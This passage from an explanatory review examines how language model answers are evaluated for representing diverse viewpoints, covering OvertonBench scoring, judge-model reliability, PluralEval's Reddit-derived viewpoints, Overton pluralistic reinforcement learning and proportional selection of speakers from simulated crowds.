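The unweighted score gives very small groups a lot of influence. Only about 60 people answered each question, and some groups had a single member. On a question about diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.25 by representing one of four groups, and that group was one person (1.7% of respondents). Under justified representation, that person would have a claim to representation only if the developer could offer about 60 options. The weighted score avoids this problem, but an answer can score well on it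 without representing any minority.

A group can also average 4, and so count as represented, even if a quarter of its members feel "not at all represented" and the rest feel fully represented. Under the study's definition, a group is represented if a majority of its members feel represented, so reporting the share who do would be clearer.

The groups seem to reflect real differences of opinion. Participants approved 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. But the program used the same votes to form the groups, so some of this difference was inevitable. A fairer check would be to form the groups from half of the votes and measure agreement on the other half.

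### Can a model stand in for the raters?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict people's ratings on the 15 political questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted a person's rating of one answer from what they had written and their ratings of the other seven. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for using the average of the person's other seven ratings.

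The reported rank correlation between the models' scores with and without the judge is 0.88. However, the judge's ratings replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so the other seven kept their human scores. Placing the eighth model at random would give an average correlation of about 0.84. The rank correlation between the judge's own scores for the models and their human scores is only about 0.26. The judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while people ranked it seventh. The models' human scores were close together, which makes their exact order hard to predict, but the judge doesn't yet look reliable enough to choose between models.

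That also limits what we can learn about newer models, which only the judge has scored. On the political questions, it gave Grok 4 a score of 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19. o4-mini had the highest score, at 0.36. All of these models are well behind the frontier of late 2026.

Among seven of the models, those that represented more groups tended to look more politically slanted to raters in another study (the correlation between representation and perceived neutrality was −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off. But an answer can plausibly look neutral because it contains little that anyone would recognise as their own view, so developers shouldn't use perceived neutrality as a measure of representation.

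### Viewpoints from online discussions

PluralEval, the method in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, takes its viewpoints from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. A model splits the comments into claims, groups similar claims and summarises each group as one viewpoint. A judge model then checks an answer for these viewpoints.

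PluralEval is cheaper than recruiting participants and works on questions that people really asked. But unlike OvertonBench, which groups people, it groups claims. One commenter can contribute to several viewpoints, so the coverage score can't show whether any person would feel represented.

Peer reviewers of *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* asked how reliable the judge was. The researchers compared it with two human annotators on 100 pairs of answers and viewpoints, half of which the judge had counted as matches. The judge and the annotators agreed 80% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. In most of the disagreements, the judge had counted a subtly different opinion on the same topic as a match, so coverage scores are probably too high. The researchers argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models because the judge is lenient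 with all of them, but it may be more lenient with long, vague answers than with short, specific ones.

Annotators also preferred PluralEval's groups to those of another method 65.5% of the time. Nobody has checked whether answers with higher scores seem more pluralistic to people. PluralEval notes that such a check is hard because a rater would need to know all the viewpoints to notice a missing one. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking people only about their own view.

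PluralEval's most useful finding is that answers cover fewer viewpoints once a user has stated a belief. In a related test, GPT-4.1 picked the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time, but 71.2% after the user had stated a belief. A mourner who mentions their faith probably wants a reply that fits it, but someone who mentions theirs while asking about a new law may still want to know what other people think. So it makes sense to run coverage tests both with and without a stated belief.

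Counting can also go wrong if an answer makes the same point in several forms. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) prevent this in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* by matching each point in an answer to at most one reference viewpoint, and each viewpoint to at most one point. When they used the number of matches as a reward in training, a model with three billion parameters scored 47 on a test of coverage, compared with 27 when they only prompted it for several perspectives. People reviewed the reference viewpoints, but another model generated them, so the trained model may have learned that model's version of the range of opinion.

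Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies that met their criteria for testing coverage of viewpoints against a human reference, and none reported coverage by country or subgroup.

### Choosing speakers from a simulated crowd

In Simulation-Augmented Generation, which Milli and colleagues proposed in 2026, a model consults simulated people before it answers. For example, if a user asks about compulsory military service, the model might simulate residents of the user's country and combine their views into one reply. Consulting thousands of simulated people for every question would be slow, so the system has to choose a few.

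*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as a problem of proportional representation. Its rule gives larger groups more than one representative. Suppose the system picks 10 of 1,000 simulated people. If 300 of the 1,000 would all value the same unchosen response at t or more, then at least three chosen responses must each be worth at least t to some member of that group. Justified representation would require only one.

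To satisfy the rule, their algorithm gives everyone a budget of 1 and sets the price of each response at n/k, which is 100 here. It starts with a high standard of approval and gradually lowers it. As soon as the people who approve a response have enough money left between them, they buy it. The algorithm would also work for the invented example, where the price is 2.5. Once the standard falls to a distance of 1, U7, U8 and U9 all approve P5 and can buy it with the 3 units they have between them.

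The system can predict each person's preferences from embeddings, choose the ten people, and generate only their responses instead of all 1,000. Kraiczy and colleagues also prove that a random sample can approximately stand in for the full population, with a sample size that grows only with the logarithm of the population. Their proofs assume that everyone's rewards have the same simple mathematical structure.

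Tests of the algorithm used political questions and Reddit requests for personal advice. The algorithm satisfied a distance-based version of the rule more often than random selection or a standard clustering method did. But the tests compared the chosen responses with the rest of the simulated crowd, because no ratings from the real people were available.

The quality of the simulated crowd therefore matters as much as the choice of speakers. Simulated members of a group often vary less than real ones and can resemble an outsider's idea of the group. If nobody in the crowd thinks like U10, the algorithm can't choose anyone who does. With ten speakers, a view held by fewer than a tenth of the people isn't guaranteed a speaker, even if the crowd represents its holders perfectly.
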